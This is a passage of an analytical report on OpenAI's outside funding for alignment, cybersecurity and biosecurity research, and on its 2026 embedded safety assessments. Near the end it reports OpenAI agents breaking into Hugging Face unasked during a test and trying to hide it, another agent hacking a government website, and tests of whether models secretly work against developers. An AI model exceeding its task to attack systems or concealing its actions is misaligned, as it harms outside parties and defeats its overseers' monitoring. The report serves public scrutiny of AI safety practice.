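These are the main events in OpenAI's outside funding for alignment, apart from the pooled fund:

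| Date | Event | Who pays | Form and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt | $10 million in grants and fellowships |
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands its Superalignment team | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 19 February 2026 | Contribution to the UK-led Alignment Project | OpenAI | $7.5 million grant |
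| By early June 2026 | AI Resilience program, which includes model safety | OpenAI Foundation, a separate nonprofit | Over $130 million in grants being finalized, for four areas together |

#### The 2023 grants and the team behind them

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* notes that developers train today's models with the help of people who judge their answers. If a much more capable model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, people couldn't reliably tell whether the code was safe. OpenAI wanted the program to fund research on whether a weak supervisor can control a stronger model, how to read a model's internal workings, and how to use AI to help people check other AI. Reading a model's internal workings well enough might make it possible to build a lie detector.

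The program offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The program's total budget was ten times that of the cybersecurity fund, and its smallest ordinary grant was nearly three times the average grant the cybersecurity fund could have afforded.

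OpenAI didn't provide all of the money. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half came from Schmidt's philanthropy, but gave no source. If that is right, OpenAI's share was at most $5 million.

The team behind the grants lasted five more months. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on social media that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never got it.

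Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer post, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's record and said its safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. Neither reply included the amount of computing power the team had received.

Leike's complaint is good evidence that something displaced alignment research at OpenAI, but he blamed products. His list of subjects that needed more attention included security and preparedness as well as alignment, so he evidently thought products had displaced work on biological and cyber risk too.

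#### Shared money

OpenAI doesn't publish its safety budget, so outsiders can't see whether spending more on cybersecurity meant spending less on alignment. Two commitments from February 2026 make a simple trade-off look unlikely. OpenAI promised $10 million in API credits to cyber defenders on 5 February, and its $7.5 million alignment grant followed two weeks later, according to MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026). If serving the models costs 30% of list price, an invented figure, the credits would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, less than the alignment grant.

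The $1 billion commitment in September reversed the balance. If the whole commitment were model access, full use of the credits could cost OpenAI up to $300 million at the same 30%, forty times the alignment grant. But OpenAI mainly gives up computing power, so its paying customers and its own researchers are the most likely to lose out. The alignment team complained about computing power in 2024, and credits on this scale could cause the same problem again. OpenAI hasn't published how it divides its chips between customers, defenders and research.

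The Foundation's grants come from a different source. Its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Its spending has since grown quickly. It approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Credits from the company don't directly reduce the Foundation's budget. They could reduce it indirectly by lowering the value of the company's shares, but the effect would be tiny.

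Within the Foundation, alignment does have to compete with other work. The resilience program covers biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba still calls alignment critical, but he writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving it, and that "we now believe it is only one part of the puzzle". This is the clearest statement that priorities have changed.

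Model safety could get a smaller share of funding than before and still receive more money, since about 8% of the $130 million would match the entire 2023 program. Zaremba gives no breakdown, so it isn't clear whether model safety will get that much. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, suggests that the Foundation was still hiring people to run this part of the program. By contrast, the Foundation's $17.2 million for SecureBio's detection work is already more than twice OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

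Medicine takes up more of the Foundation's funding than either biosecurity or cybersecurity. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April 2026. In September it added more than $125 million for scientific data on subjects such as cancer vaccines and failed drugs (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). The total is at least $225 million, compared with $130 million for all four areas of resilience.

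#### Moved staff

There is little evidence that OpenAI moved alignment researchers to biological or cyber work. Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team in late 2023, also helped create the alignment grants, so at least one senior person worked on both. The leaders of the Superalignment team left the company. OpenAI may have disbanded the Preparedness team in 2026, although it denies this. If it did, the people who measured biological and cyber risk fared no better than those who worked on alignment.

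OpenAI announced that Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, was moving to the OpenAI Foundation to lead its resilience work. His new job includes model safety, so his appointment doesn't show a move away from alignment. In September 2026 the Foundation also added Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, to its board.

Displacement may be a more serious problem among the outside organizations. Few of them can test an advanced model well, and OpenAI calls on some of those for several kinds of work. METR studies how AI agents behave inside AI companies, and one of its researchers helped run the biology trial with 153 novices. That trial kept four people busy for more than a year. An alignment assessment that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 called for six people for four months, which is at most half as much labor. More money can't quickly increase the number of experienced evaluators,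 so a large biology trial could delay other tests even if its funding came from elsewhere.

#### A closed program

Neither OpenAI's cybersecurity grants nor its Los Alamos study needed money from the alignment program, though the timing looks suspicious. Applications for the alignment grants closed in February 2024, and the team ended in May. OpenAI publicized eight of its cybersecurity grantees in June and announced the Los Alamos study in July. But the cybersecurity program was already a year old, and Los Alamos paid for its own research.

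More than two years passed between the launch of the 2023 grants and OpenAI's next large commitment to outside alignment research, and OpenAI kept making cybersecurity grants during that time. Some of its money still reached alignment researchers through the pooled fund, whose 2025 grants included one to Apollo Research for detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. OpenAI had lost the team that designed its first alignment program, which is a simpler explanation for the delay in starting another than its interest in cybersecurity, though that interest may have contributed.

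OpenAI's February 2026 contribution to the Alignment Project gave the company much less influence than its cybersecurity grants do. The project belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had already invited and reviewed proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the money would let AISI fund more of the projects it had vetted and would not affect how it chose them. The projects cover subjects including game theory, cryptography, cognitive science and the theory of computation.

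OpenAI argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in more theoretical work. It also wanted some research to be useful even if today's main methods stop working, which is a sensible reason to fund people who disagree with OpenAI.

The fund totaled more than £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total, enough for about 12 projects of average size. The case that this money made a difference is stronger than the case for most of the cybersecurity papers, because AISI had good proposals waiting and a limited budget. Capacity reported that a second round would follow later in 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program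 that year as unlikely.

There is good evidence that alignment work lost resources inside OpenAI in 2024, but little evidence that outside biological or cyber work was the reason.

### Published methods, patches and stronger models

OpenAI's outside work produced resources anyone can use, including the grantees' code, the trial results and hundreds of accepted patches. Other researchers don't need OpenAI's permission to build on a method such as separating instructions from data. The Los Alamos study and the larger trial also showed how many participants such research needs, which should keep the next team from repeating an expensive mistake about sample size.

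Outside experts also helped make the models more capable. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that specialists from academic, government and commercial laboratories were helping it find gaps in its models' cybersecurity skills. They also supplied structured examples of advanced reasoning for training. SpecterOps, a security company that OpenAI hired to attack its systems, was helping create more skills training for the models. OpenAI described this work separately from its grants, so the work isn't evidence that grantees' research was used to develop the models.

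OpenAI wanted its models to lead the industry at finding and fixing flaws in code. But attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw first, so training a model to help one also makes it more useful to the other. OpenAI was therefore paying outsiders to increase an ability that its own framework treats as dangerous. It later gave other outsiders subsidized access to the resulting models, partly to protect them from similar models.

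Other developers were also improving their models, so defenders would have needed good tools even if OpenAI had stopped improving its own. A model that can explain a flaw clearly and write a safe patch is also more useful to the software's owner than to an attacker. Still, the access programs look less generous if some of the danger comes from OpenAI's own training choices.

It's hard to tell how much the outside examples mattered, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without them. Its models improved at many unrelated subjects in the same period, so Astra would probably have become very good at hacking without the examples, though perhaps somewhat later. Writing them also took time that security experts could have spent protecting systems such as hospital networks.

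### What Hugging Face revealed about the categories

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what they had done. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. The outside programs, however, were mostly built to guard against people who want to misuse a model. Checking IDs, banning accounts and limiting access to approved organizations all control who can use a model, so they would not have stopped an agent that OpenAI itself was running.

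The framework's cybersecurity category identified a dangerous ability, but the safeguards around the test failed to contain it. The category measures what a model can do, whoever gives the orders, and a High rating triggers protections against a model that misbehaves on its own.

The framework was weaker on whether a model would use that ability unprompted. OpenAI had moved most of the old autonomy category to a lower tier in 2025. Some outside work addressed the problem, including METR's study of agents inside AI companies, which took place four months before the break-in. According to UMBC's *OpenAI research grants* (2023), OpenAI had also offered grants in December 2023 for research on agentic systems, which pursue complex goals with little supervision. Most of the outside work addressed misuse, however, which is perhaps the best argument that the focus on human attackers had a real drawback.

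The incident increased the pressure on OpenAI. California sued the company in November, describing the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has also admitted to other incidents, and one of its agents hacked an Australian government website.

### More outside testing, with limits

Years of outside testing in biology and cybersecurity gave OpenAI some practice at letting outsiders examine its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that such tests check the company's safety claims and protect it from its own blind spots. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers, although Anthropic did best overall. Public rankings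 like this give competitors a reason to invite outside testers too.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations would work inside the company. Their assessments cover alignment and the safeguards around models in training and internal use, not biological weapons or hacking by customers.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
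| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training to find problems |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Apollo's six-person team has four months and will publish two reports. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests can't provoke them into it, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will have access to unreleased models, training data, and records of behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This is much more access than the testers of ChatGPT agent had, who mostly saw the model and its safeguards.

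OpenAI's program for outside assessors is a smaller step than the company promised. In September, after Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman pledged to do the same. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that the program falls short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Head Topics reposted the NPR story as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

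Access to employees is especially valuable because they know which problems are missing from the official documents. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

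OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a careless visitor could leak a model or a customer's data. But the rule most worth changing is the one that bars employees from approaching an assessor privately, because it mostly protects OpenAI from embarrassment.

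The earlier biological and cyber testing probably made these agreements easier to write, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for them. The agreements followed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's offer, and OpenAI connects them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had promised independent assessments of its safety controls.
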